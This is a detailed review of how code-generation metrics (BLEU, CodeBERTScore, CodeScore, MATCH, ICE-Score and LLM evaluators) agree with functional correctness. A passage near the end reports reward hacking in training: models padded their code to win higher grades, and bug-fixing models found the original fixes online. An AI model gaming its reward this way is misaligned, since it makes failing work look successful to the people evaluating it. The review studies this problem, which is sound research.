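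One developer graded 375 translated methods from each of three systems on how well they matched the function of the reference. The average Spearman correlation with these grades was .775 for RUBY and .583 for BLEU. Comparing dependency graphs alone gave higher correlations, .82 to .93, but only on the better-formed methods for which graphs could be built. For one system, Tran and colleagues could build dependency graphs for only 75 of the 375 methods and syntax trees for only 123, because the rest of the code was too broken to analyse.

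The three levels also use different scales. Changing one node in a pair of 20-node trees lowers the score by 1/40, while changing one token in a pair of 20-token strings takes one deletion and one addition and lowers it by 2/20. A program can therefore gain points just because a parser accepts it. This may be useful when many outputs are broken, as they were in 2019, but it does little to show which of two well-formed programs is correct. CodeBLEU also needs a parser, and Zhou and colleagues note that it can't fully evaluate useful fragments such as the first line of a loop.

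Broken code doesn't cause this problem for BLEU, but BLEU checks order only within stretches of four tokens. Tran and colleagues rearranged the pieces of one system's translations without changing the average BLEU score, but the developer's average grade fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale up to 1.

*CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) addresses the further problem that unrelated programs share many n-grams simply because they are in the same language. Almost any two Java programs, for example, contain semicolons and a closing parenthesis followed by an opening brace. CrystalBLEU finds the 500 most common n-grams of one to four tokens in a large collection of code and leaves them out of both the numerator and the denominator of each precision. The rest of the calculation is the same as for BLEU.

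Eghbali and Pradel judged metrics by "distinguishability", the average similarity between programs that solve the same problem divided by the average similarity between programs that solve different problems. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on Java solutions from a programming-contest site, CrystalBLEU reached 5.96, BLEU 2.36 and CodeBLEU 1.44. But they showed that the ratio is easy to inflate. If a metric gives averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2, and squaring every score would raise it to about 4 without changing the order of any two programs. By raising their own metric's scores to a high power, they reached a ratio of 120,000.

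### Scores of programs that pass and fail

Removing common n-grams doesn't help with the Java example from the first section. The reference goes through a list with a for-each loop, keeps a counter, and returns the counter when it finds the item or −1 if it doesn't. The wrong candidate has the same loop and comparison but returns true or false. The correct candidate loops over a numeric index and fetches each element by position. Zhou and colleagues report that CrystalBLEU, like BLEU, scores the wrong candidate higher.

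Applying the BLEU formula to the individual Java tokens gives 0.58 for the wrong program and 0.50 for the correct one. The wrong program scores higher even though the brevity penalty cuts its score by 22% for being shorter than the reference. It shares 21 consecutive tokens with the reference, including the loop header and the comparison. The correct program needs tokens to get the list's size and its elements, which the reference never does.

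Chen and colleagues checked whether such cases are common. They calculated BLEU for all HumanEval programs by the 12-billion-parameter Codex and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen tasks. They found considerable overlap between the two distributions and concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more working programs. They gave no summary figure, so the plots show that the problem exists but not how large it is. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) compared whole tasks for a 137-billion-parameter model and found little correlation between the share of a task's programs that solved it and the programs' average BLEU score.

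Zhou and colleagues later reported figures for HumanEval. Their "Kendall-Tau" is the gamma from the previous section. Leaving out ties, (1 + gamma)/2 is the share of pass-fail pairs in which the passing program has the higher score, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74% | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| CrystalBLEU | 74% | 52% | 70% | 56% |
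| CodeBLEU | 75% | 59% | 68% | 63% |
| ROUGE-L | 75% | 63% | 67% | 64% |
| chrF | 77% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| METEOR | 78% | 65% | 71% | 66% |

Overlap scores give some information about correctness, but a user who picked the higher-scoring of two programs would often pick the wrong one. The differences between metrics are small in Python, where the standard deviation across three runs was about four or five percentage points. In C++, chrF and METEOR outperform BLEU more clearly.

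CrystalBLEU is no better than BLEU in any of the four languages, despite its high distinguishability. The distinguishability test compares solutions to different problems, which look alike because they share common n-grams. Here both programs attempt the same task, so a wrong attempt often shares the rarer, task-specific n-grams as well.

Despite its lead, METEOR can still miss small differences that make a program wrong. In one HumanEval task, it scores an incorrect program higher than a correct one. The task is to count how often a string occurs in a longer one, including overlapping occurrences. After each match, the correct program moves forward one character, while the incorrect one moves forward by the length of the string and so misses the overlaps.

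### How large a lead between two models must be

Evtikhiev and colleagues used the graded Python answers of CoNaLa to test, for six metrics, whether errors on single programs average out when researchers compare models. They compared a baseline model, three versions of a model called tranX, and Codex. On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages were:

| | Baseline | tranX | tranX, pretrained | tranX, pretrained and reranked | Codex |
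|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8.7 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| chrF | 17.5 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| BLEU | 12.4 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| CodeBLEU | 31.0 | 33.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 46.6 |

The programmers rated Codex almost 20 points above the best tranX model, but the two have about the same BLEU score. This may be because tranX had trained on CoNaLa and learned the style of its answers, while Codex was given only three examples. CodeBLEU scores Codex highest but gives the other four models nearly the same score, although the programmers rated the best of them more than four times as high as the worst.

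Five models make only ten pairs, too few to determine how large a lead must be to be reliable. Evtikhiev and colleagues created more than 3,000 pairs by adding synthetic models, made by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's worst answers with the best available ones, or the reverse. For each pair, they repeatedly resampled the tasks and accepted one model as better if it was ahead with 95% confidence. They did this once with metric scores and once with programmers' grades, and counted a mismatch whenever the two conclusions differed.

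| Metric | Mismatches, lead of 2–5 points | 5–10 points | 10 or more | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.7% |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 14.2% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 16.5% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 19.2% |

The first three columns contain only pairs with a statistically significant difference in the metric. The last column also includes pairs without one.

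Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that a lead of at least five points is needed on CoNaLa. But by their own standard of at most 5% mismatches, five points are enough only for chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY, while a lead of about ten is needed for BLEU, METEOR and CodeBLEU. Papers had reported improvements such as 29 to 30 BLEU as progress, though a one-point gain is far below either threshold.

chrF came out ahead mainly because it left fewer pairs undecided. The percentages imply about 365 pairs in which BLEU showed no significant difference but the programmers did, against about 390 for CodeBLEU and 140 for chrF. When CodeBLEU did name a winner, it was wrong about as often as chrF (roughly 155 and 140 pairs). CoNaLa answers are mostly one line long, so a comparison of characters has more to work with than one of four-token sequences or syntax trees. On individual CoNaLa answers, Zhou and colleagues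 also found chrF ahead, with a gamma of .470 against .374 for BLEU and .350 for CodeBLEU.

The 3,000 pairs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests because they include synthetic variants of the same models. Each original model has up to 16 variants, so BLEU's failure to separate Codex from the best tranX model can recur in up to 17 × 17 = 289 comparisons. A different selection of models might have changed the ranking of the metrics. Evtikhiev and colleagues still recommended chrF as the standard overlap metric, with a significance test. According to *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), most evaluations since their study have used test correctness instead.

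### Where overlap metrics are still useful

Overlap metrics need no graphics processor, and the purely textual ones work in any programming language, even on incomplete code. If two small models fail nearly every test, their pass rates can't show which is closer to producing working code, but their overlap scores might.

The scores are repeatable too, if everyone uses the same settings. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of scripts for driving simulations, removes the 500 most common n-grams when computing CrystalBLEU, while *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) removes 50. Tran and colleagues published no reference implementation of RUBY, so Evtikhiev and colleagues had to write their own.

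Overlap should be most informative when a task consists mainly of calling the right project functions with the right arguments. Such tasks have fewer correct solutions, and a program that names the wrong function loses points for a real error. The closest evidence comes from the second dataset in Evtikhiev and colleagues' study, which contains Python classes for cards in the game Hearthstone. Nearly every class inherits from one of three parent classes and has the same two methods, and the main task is to fill in the card's name, cost, type and effects.

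Here the recommended minimum lead was two points. Above it, chrF and ROUGE-L agreed with the programmers on every pair with a significant difference, while BLEU disagreed on about a quarter of such pairs, even when the lead was four points or more. CodeBLEU showed no significant difference for 356 of 435 pairs, but the programmers did see one in three quarters of those. All the pairs came from two original models and 66 cards, so the results give modest support for using chrF and ROUGE-L on rigidly structured code and none for using BLEU. Even in such code, a card with the wrong cost can differ from the reference by a single digit.

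## Metrics built on embeddings or trained on test results

Overlap metrics give little or no credit to a program that calls the right function under a different name. Embedding metrics and trained metrics both use neural networks to address this problem.

### How CodeBERTScore works

A neural language model represents each token of a text as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) used such vectors to score translations and image captions. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means the same thing, but BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" because it shares more words with the reference.

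CodeBERTScore applies this method to programs. Zhou and colleagues put the task description in front of both the reference solution and the generated program, then feed the two resulting texts to CodeBERT, a network trained to fill in hidden tokens in code. They had further trained one version of CodeBERT for each of five languages (Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript).

Next they mask the task description, leaving its vectors out of the comparison. The description still influences the vectors of the code that follows it, and including it raised tau from .50 to .52 in one of their tests. They also mask every token without letters or digits, such as brackets and commas, except arithmetic operators. Taken literally, this rule also masks comparison operators such as == and !=. The one wrong token in the palindrome example from the first section would then be masked and could lower the score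 only by changing its neighbours' vectors.

The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between token i of the reference, which has m tokens after masking, and token j of the generated program, which has n. Each token takes its best match in the other program, and the averages of these matches give precision and recall:

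$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij} \qquad\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}$$

The final score is one of two combinations:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad\qquad F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

F1 treats precision and recall alike, while F3 depends mostly on recall.

Suppose the reference is `return max(a, b)` and the model writes only `max(a, b)`. With invented but plausible similarities, the matrix might be:

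| Reference token | max | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| max | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The highest value in every column is 0.95, so precision is 0.95. The highest values in the rows are 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, so recall, their average, is 0.86. F1 is 0.90 and F3 is 0.87. F3 is lower because it gives more weight to recall, which the missing `return` reduces.

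Several tokens can share the same best match, and token order affects the score only to the extent that the network has encoded it in the vectors. Zhou and colleagues also give rare tokens more weight, which the example leaves out.

### Results on HumanEval and CoNaLa

On HumanEval, CodeBERTScore was about as good as METEOR, the best overlap metric. In the table, gamma counts only pairs of programs for the same task.

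| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore, gamma | .553 | .327 | .422 | .319 |
| METEOR, gamma | .558 | .301 | .418 | .324 |
| CodeBERTScore, Spearman | .369 | .393 | .415 | .402 |
| METEOR, Spearman | .383 | .321 | .402 | .415 |

METEOR was slightly ahead in Java and JavaScript on both measures. Averaged over the four languages, CodeBERTScore's gamma was only .005 higher, while the standard deviations across three runs were between .05 and .09. The only sizeable lead was in the Spearman correlation for C++. Given one passing and one failing program, CodeBERTScore scored the passing one higher 78% of the time in Java, 71% in Python, and 66% in C++ and JavaScript.

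It did better on CoNaLa, with a tau of .517 against programmers' grades, compared with .470 for chrF. Many CoNaLa questions have several right answers that use different library functions, so matching different names for similar operations helps.

The comparisons slightly favour CodeBERTScore because Zhou and colleagues tuned it for correlation on the same datasets. They took the vectors from layer 7 for CoNaLa and Java, layer 9 for Python, layer 10 for C++ and layer 11 for JavaScript. They also used F1 for CoNaLa but F3 for HumanEval. They didn't tune any settings for the overlap metrics. Their three-fold cross-validation should limit the advantage. However, a researcher with a new dataset and no tests can't choose a layer this way.

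Ghoummaid and colleagues repeated both comparisons and again found CodeBERTScore ahead of chrF on CoNaLa (.577 to .507). On HumanEval, METEOR did much worse than before, but chrF's tau was within .025 of CodeBERTScore's in every language. They also used MBPP-Eval, a set of basic Python tasks with generated programs and their test results. CodeBERTScore's Spearman correlation there was .338, lower than the .375 for ROUGE-1, which counts only shared single tokens.

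### Likeness to a reference is still not correctness

CodeBERTScore can match tokens that look nothing alike. Zhou and colleagues show that it aligns `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`, which both calculate a square root, and `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)`, which both delete a folder. The last two names have similar vectors because programmers use them in similar places, but they aren't interchangeable, because `os.rmdir` fails if the folder isn't empty.

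A single wrong token also has little effect on an average. Suppose the model writes `min` instead of `max`, the similarity of these two tokens is 0.85, and all other tokens match at 0.95. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.925 in the four-token example, and by only 0.0025 in a function with 40 tokens. A correct program that uses a different algorithm would probably lose much more.

*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* evaluated CodeBERTScore on the outputs of ten models for HumanEval and MBPP, the benchmark behind MBPP-Eval. The metric had a correlation of .16 with passing the tests and .72 with editing effort, measured by how few characters one would have to change to turn the program into the reference. The first figure is a Pearson correlation with a two-valued outcome and the second is a Kendall correlation, so they aren't exactly comparable,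 but the gap is large enough to suggest that CodeBERTScore mostly measures closeness to the reference text.

The averages for whole models point the same way:

| Model and benchmark | Programs that pass | CodeBERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-13B, HumanEval | 2% | .737 |
| StarChat2-15B, HumanEval | 37% | .500 |
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 67% | .857 |
| WizardCoder-13B, MBPP | 1% | .752 |
| CodeGemma-7B, MBPP | 49% | .749 |

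On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote the best programs and received the highest score, but a model that solved almost no tasks scored well above one that solved more than a third.

Nearly all the scores are high, partly because even unrelated programs average 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version of each score F, (F − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average for unrelated programs in that language. In Java, 0.89 becomes 0.5 and 0.78 becomes 0. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but can't make the metric more accurate, because the programs stay in the same order.

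An example from Ghoummaid and colleagues shows how hard it is to set a cut-off score that separates correct programs from wrong ones. On a task to count the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are odd, a wrong Java program scored 0.699 and a correct one scored 0.763. The correct program's score was below the average that Zhou and colleagues reported for unrelated code, although the two teams may have used different settings.

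### CodeScore

*CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argued that a network trained only to predict tokens hasn't learned to evaluate code and should be trained on test results. Its metric, also called CodeScore, joins the generated program with the task description, the reference solution, or both, into one input text. Because the network processes this text as a whole, it can learn which differences from the reference matter. CodeBERTScore can't, because it compares two separately computed sets of vectors by a fixed rule. CodeScore's network, a pretrained code model called UniXcoder, condenses the text into one vector. A few further layers use that vector to estimate the share of tests the program would pass and the probability that it runs on every test input without an error.

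Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat{y}-y)^2 - \log p$$

Here y is the true share of tests passed, ŷ is the estimate, and p is the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome (running or failing to run). If a program runs and passes 30% of its tests, and the network predicts a 50% pass rate and an 80% chance of running, the loss is 0.04 + 0.22 = 0.26. The second term separates programs that crash from programs that run but return wrong answers, since both may pass no tests.

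The training data, APPS-Eval, contains 267,162 programs that Codex and two families of smaller models generated for the tasks in APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. Dong and colleagues raised the average number of tests per task from 13 to 181 by creating inputs and running a correct solution on them to get the correct outputs. Training on all three forms of input together raised the Spearman correlation of the version with both task and reference from .54 to .70.

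The table gives Spearman correlations with the share of the extended tests that the code passed. Dong and colleagues trained CodeScore further on MBPP-Eval before testing it there, but did no training on HE-Eval, which they built from HumanEval.

| Metric | APPS-Eval | MBPP-Eval | HE-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScore, task and reference | .704 | .603 | .660 |
| CodeScore, reference only | .669 | .600 | .638 |
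| CodeScore, task only | .649 | .572 | .622 |
| CodeBERTScore | .180 | .249 | .320 |
| CodeBLEU | .153 | .290 | .331 |
| The benchmark's original tests | .411 | .683 | .698 |

CodeScore performs far better than the untrained metrics, and only slightly worse without a reference solution. It is also much faster than running the tests. The reported times for the APPS-Eval test set are 26 seconds for BLEU, less than 20 minutes for CodeScore and about six days for running all the tests.

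Only 0.11% of the test programs in APPS-Eval, about 37 of 33,395, passed every test. The correlation of .704 therefore reflects almost entirely how well CodeScore ranks failing programs by the share of tests they pass, and is little evidence of whether it can recognise a correct one. MBPP-Eval and HE-Eval are more informative about this because 8% and 16% of their programs pass every test. The share of tests passed also isn't always a good measure of how close a program is to being correct. If a function should answer yes or no and the right answer is no in 80% of the tests, a program that always answers no passes 80% of them.

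Dong and colleagues also conclude from the APPS-Eval results that CodeScore can be more reliable than a small set of tests. But they measured both against the extended tests, and CodeScore had learned to predict results on tests generated in the same way. On average, programs passed 18% of the extended tests and 10% of the originals, so the two sets apparently differ in difficulty as well as size. On the other two datasets, the original tests had a higher correlation than CodeScore.

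The Spearman formula in the CodeScore paper covers all programs at once rather than one task at a time. A metric can do well on such a pooled measure by recognising easy tasks (see the second section). CodeScore takes the task description as input, so it could learn to do this.

### MATCH

The training of MATCH is based on pairs of a task description and a program. One network turns the description into a vector and another does the same for the program. A further layer maps both into a shared space, where the score f is the cosine between them. The loss for each pair depends on whether the program passed its tests:

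$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} 1 - f & \text{if it passed}\\ \max(0,\; f - m) & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}$$

The first line pulls a correct program toward its task. The second pushes a wrong program away until its similarity to the task is no higher than a chosen margin m. With a margin of 0.2, a wrong program with a similarity of 0.5 has a loss of 0.3, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has no loss. Researchers call this contrastive learning. When the labels are grades or shares of tests passed, MATCH instead learns to predict them by minimizing squared error, as CodeScore does.

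For HumanEval, Ghoummaid and colleagues trained MATCH on some of the benchmark's Codex programs and tested it on others, repeating this with five random splits. They also ran ICE-Score with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives tau followed by Spearman.

| Metric | Java | Python | JavaScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | .673 / .701 | .668 / .701 | .439 / .630 | .494 / .688 |
| ICE-Score | .616 / .504 | .341 / .310 | .540 / .437 | .509 / .485 |
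| CodeBERTScore | .547 / .403 | .464 / .418 | .331 / .389 | .331 / .390 |

For JavaScript and C++, ICE-Score has the higher tau, but MATCH has a much higher Spearman correlation. Ghoummaid and colleagues don't give their formula for tau. It can't be tau-b on the same pool of programs, because ICE-Score's tau is higher than its Spearman correlation, and tau-b is never higher than Spearman when outcomes are pass/fail. The figures for the older metrics resemble those of Zhou and colleagues, so tau is probably gamma computed within tasks and Spearman is probably pooled across tasks. If so, ICE-Score's tau slightly overstates its performance, because gamma leaves out the many pairs of programs to which ICE-Score gives the same grade.

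The pattern would also mean that some of MATCH's lead comes from having learned which tasks are easy. Ghoummaid and colleagues describe the splits as random and don't say that they kept all programs for a task together. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, with close to 200 Codex programs each. If they split individual programs at random, nearly every task in the test set was also in the training set, and MATCH could have learned how often Codex solved it. The training set could also have contained near copies of the test programs. Untrained metrics have no such advantage, so the HumanEval table may overstate how much MATCH would outperform them on a new task.

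Ghoummaid and colleagues ran CodeScore only on MBPP-Eval, whose labels it needs for training, so there is no direct comparison with CodeScore on HumanEval. They used the MBPP-Eval splits that Dong and colleagues had published.

| Metric on MBPP-Eval | Tau | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | .374 | .516 | .574 |
| CodeScore, task only | .341 | .488 | .577 |
| ICE-Score | .275 | .330 | .322 |
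| CodeBERTScore | .240 | .338 | .302 |

MATCH and CodeScore perform similarly, and both do much better than the metrics without training. Dong and colleagues had reported a Spearman correlation of .572 for the same version of CodeScore, which would put it ahead of MATCH, so it isn't clear which is better. The versions of CodeScore that also take a reference as input did slightly better than MATCH in both papers' results.

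Even a well-trained metric can score a nearly correct program too high. Ghoummaid and colleagues show a Python program that should pick out words with a given number of consonants but counts capital vowels as consonants. It fails the tests, yet MATCH gives it 0.774. They present this score as a strength because a developer could easily fix the program, but someone who uses MATCH to accept code without reading it would consider it a false acceptance.

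### Code unlike the training data

A trained metric may learn patterns in its training data that are unrelated to correctness. Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason for leaving BERTScore untrained, warning that metrics fitted to human judgments may generalise poorly to new domains.

The best evidence against this worry is CodeScore's correlation of .660 on HE-Eval. The tasks in HE-Eval were not in CodeScore's training data, and their descriptions are much shorter than those in APPS. Some of the programs also came from models absent from the training data, including GPT-4 and CodeLlama. But HE-Eval consists of short Python functions, like the training data, and many of its programs came from the same older models as the training programs. Dong and colleagues don't give separate results for each model, so it's unclear how well CodeScore judged GPT-4's mistakes. They describe CodeScore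 as best suited to single Python functions. Its input is also limited to 1,024 tokens for the program, the task and any reference combined.

MATCH has weaker evidence of this kind. Ghoummaid and colleagues trained a new version for each dataset and don't report how a version trained on one performs on another. They call its effectiveness on entirely new tasks uncertain. A company with COBOL code and no tests, one of the situations that motivated MATCH, therefore can't predict from the published correlations how well the metric would work on its code. It would first have to test or grade some of its own programs to train the metric and check it.

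CodeBERTScore needs no labels, and Zhou and colleagues found that the general CodeBERT model works almost as well as their language-specific versions. CodeBERTScore should therefore lose less accuracy in a new setting than metrics trained on test results, but it is less accurate to begin with.

### Choosing among several programs

Many systems generate several programs for a task and keep the one with the highest score. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (Pujar, Ceka and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods and mentions LEVER, which trains a model on execution results to check the candidates.

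When a metric is used to choose among generated programs, generating more candidates helps only up to a point. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 programs for a task are correct, and the metric gives its top score to 90 of them and to 45 of the 900 wrong ones. With enough candidates, at least one will almost certainly have the top score, and the chance that the chosen program is correct approaches 90/135, or 67%. To raise that limit much, the metric would have to give its top score to fewer wrong programs.

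*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured selection on much larger programs. The study used 104 tasks that each ask for a complete software project, with up to four attempts per task by models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Its evaluator is a language-model agent that turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Unlike the metrics above, it runs code, but it has no access to a ready-made test suite. The team compared the evaluator's scores with the share of the original project's unit tests that each attempt passed.

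Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks where the attempt the evaluator scores highest also has the highest unit-test score. Regret is the average difference in unit-test score between the best attempt and the one the evaluator scores highest. Kendall's tau here is (C − D) divided by the number of pairs with different unit-test scores, so pairs that the evaluator scores equally count as zero.

| Evaluator model | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Tau |
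|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | .052 | .579 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | .054 | .553 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | .080 | .493 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | .087 | .420 |

All four evaluators did better than random choice, which would pick the best of four attempts about 25% of the time. Even the best evaluator chose a weaker attempt for three tasks in ten, though this lowered the share of unit tests passed by only five percentage points on average.

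The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. With 104 tasks, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of almost five points, and the team reports that Qwen 3.7 Plus varied by about ten points between runs. Better instructions appeared to raise Qwen 3.6 Plus's accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%. The gains came when the team told the evaluator to test each project as a whole and to read only the code it needed. But in the comparison above, what seems to be the same model with the same final instructions reached only 62.6%. The better instructions didn't improve regret.

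An evaluator that ranks attempts well isn't always the best filter. When the team kept only attempts that scored at least 8, DeepSeek V4 Pro's selections passed 61.1% of their unit tests on average, compared with 59.5% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, even though DeepSeek's tau was much lower. Tau depends on how an evaluator orders attempts at the same task, while filtering by a fixed cutoff requires a given score to mean the same quality on every task.

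### Using a score as a training signal

The simplest way to use such scores in training is to fine-tune a model on the programs that score highly. The Qwen team did this with Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.4 on their project-writing benchmark before training. Fine-tuning on 9,139 programs that passed the filter raised this to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 programs, without the filter, gave 24.8. Most of the gain therefore came from the fine-tuning rather than the filter. The filter's extra 1.9 points may be real, but the unfiltered run's score changed by more than that between checkpoints, falling by 2.0 points and then rising by 3.6.

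In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write those that earned high rewards. Dong and colleagues suggest using CodeScore as feedback for training but don't test this use. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for similarity on four models with seven to eight billion parameters. The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after training with this reward.

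| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4% → 86.6% | 29.7% → 28.0% |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8% → 84.1% | 33.4% → 33.6% |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2% → 68.9% | 13.4% → 7.1% |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1% → 64.0% | 17.4% → 18.8% |

Some of these changes are small (1.8 points on HumanEval is three tasks), but there is no consistent gain, and DiffuCoder lost almost half its score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems. Rewarding test results didn't always help either, raising Qwen2.5-Coder to 91.5% on HumanEval but lowering DiffuCoder to 59.1%. Ouyang and colleagues got the most consistent results across the four models with a reward from static checking, which analyses code for errors without running it.

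Training a model on a score can also weaken the score's agreement with correctness. In the example with 1,000 programs, the 45 wrong programs with the top score receive the same reward as the 90 correct ones. If such wrong programs are easier for the model to learn to write, it will produce more of them, and a top score will be less likely to mean that a program is correct. A correlation measured before training therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will stay accurate.

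*The Verification Horizon* doesn't report tau again after training, but it describes this process in two other experiments. In the first, the team trained models to build web pages and used a language model's grades of the source code and screenshots as the reward. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their grades. An evaluator that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this problem and led to better results.

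The second experiment used real tests as the reward. The models had to fix bugs in existing software, and some learned shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. The team trained one model with the tests alone and another with the tests plus a penalty for shortcuts. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, the first model passed the tests on 68.8% of its attempts on average and the second on 61.1%. Without the attempts that used a shortcut, the figures were 40.2% and 60.5%.

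## ICE-Score: asking a language model to grade code

ICE-Score gives a general-purpose LLM written instructions for grading code, so it doesn't need the training that CodeScore and MATCH require. Zhuo released it in April 2023 and published the paper in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2024. The method is a simplified version of G-Eval, a metric for summaries and dialogue that appeared in March 2023.

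### From G-Eval to ICE-Score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade texts by filling in a form, as a human annotator would. The researchers write a short introduction to the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5, and the model generates a list of evaluation steps from them. To grade a summary of a news article, the model then receives these instructions and steps along with the article and the summary. The prompt ends with the word "Coherence" and a colon, so the model writes the grade next.

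Liu and colleagues didn't use that grade directly. They averaged all possible grades $s_i$, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

They did this because the models nearly always answered in whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, and sometimes gave most texts the same grade. Suppose a model grades two texts from 0 to 4. It gives the first a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1, and the second a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 0 with probability 0.4. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.6 and 2.4. Liu and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they estimated them by asking for each grade 20 times at temperature 1, a setting that makes the answers vary randomly.

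On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of .514 with those ratings. The best earlier metric, a trained one, reached .474, and ROUGE-L reached only .165.

Zhuo kept the form but dropped two parts of the method. ICE-Score's evaluation steps are a fixed text, and the model answers once per program at temperature 0, which makes it choose its most likely grade. Grading 20 programs for each HumanEval task in four languages therefore takes at most 13,120 answers, compared with 262,400 at 20 answers per program.

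Zhuo dropped the weighted score, arguing that temperature 0 makes it unnecessary. Temperature 0 removes most of the random variation between answers, but Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting to break ties, and they also used it with GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. Without it, GPT-3.5's Spearman correlation fell from .401 to .346, and GPT-4's only from .514 to .502. Leaving out the generated steps lowered GPT-4's to .500.

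The main ICE-Score results come from a GPT-3.5 model, so the simplification may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Zhuo didn't test a version with either part restored. The ICE-Score paper's introduction can be read as claiming higher correlations than G-Eval, but the paper's tables contain no G-Eval results.

One advantage of fixed steps is that nobody needs to check them for each new criterion. Generated steps can contain errors. In one set that Liu and colleagues print, for example, the scale runs from 1 to 10 but the highest grade is 5.

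### The prompt

The prompt starts with a general introduction taken almost word for word from G-Eval. It instructs the model to rate a code snippet written for a problem on one criterion only. It also keeps G-Eval's request to leave the document open while reviewing, which makes sense only for a human annotator.

Next comes one of two criteria, each graded from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Usefulness | Functional correctness |
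|---|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the problem | fails all possible tests |
| 1 | contains relevant information, but starting from scratch is easier | no description |
| 2 | needs significant changes but is still useful | no description |
| 3 | needs slight changes | no description |
| 4 | solves the problem | passes all possible tests |

The usefulness scale follows the one that Evtikhiev and colleagues gave programmers to grade the CoNaLa answers, so the model and the programmers grade by the same criterion.

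For functional correctness, Zhuo instructs the model to consider "all possible unit tests", ignore the length of the code and assess the logic line by line. The prompt contains no tests and nothing runs the program, so the model has to come up with inputs that might make the program fail and predict how it would handle them.

The correctness criteria also mention the reference code twice. Zhuo prints only this version of the criteria and says the evaluation steps change slightly when there is a reference, but doesn't mention changing the criteria when there is none. If the reference-free judge received the same criteria, Zhuo asked it to rely on its understanding of reference code it hadn't been given.

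The instructions end with three evaluation steps. The model should read the problem and identify what the program has to do, compare the program with the problem, and assign a grade. The problem and the program follow, with the reference solution if there is one.

### One program through the prompt

The software that Zhuo published includes an example. The problem is to return the sum of a list of integers, and the program to grade is:

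```python
sum = 0
for i in range(len(list)):
    sum += list[i]
return sum
```

A judge following the three steps would note that the program has to add up every integer, see that the loop adds the value at every position to the total, and give a 4 for usefulness. The snippet is the inside of a function without its first line, and Python rejects a `return` outside a function, so somebody would have to put the snippet into a function before testing it. Zhuo expected LLMs to cope with such untidy code, which is a practical advantage over tests and over metrics that need a parser.

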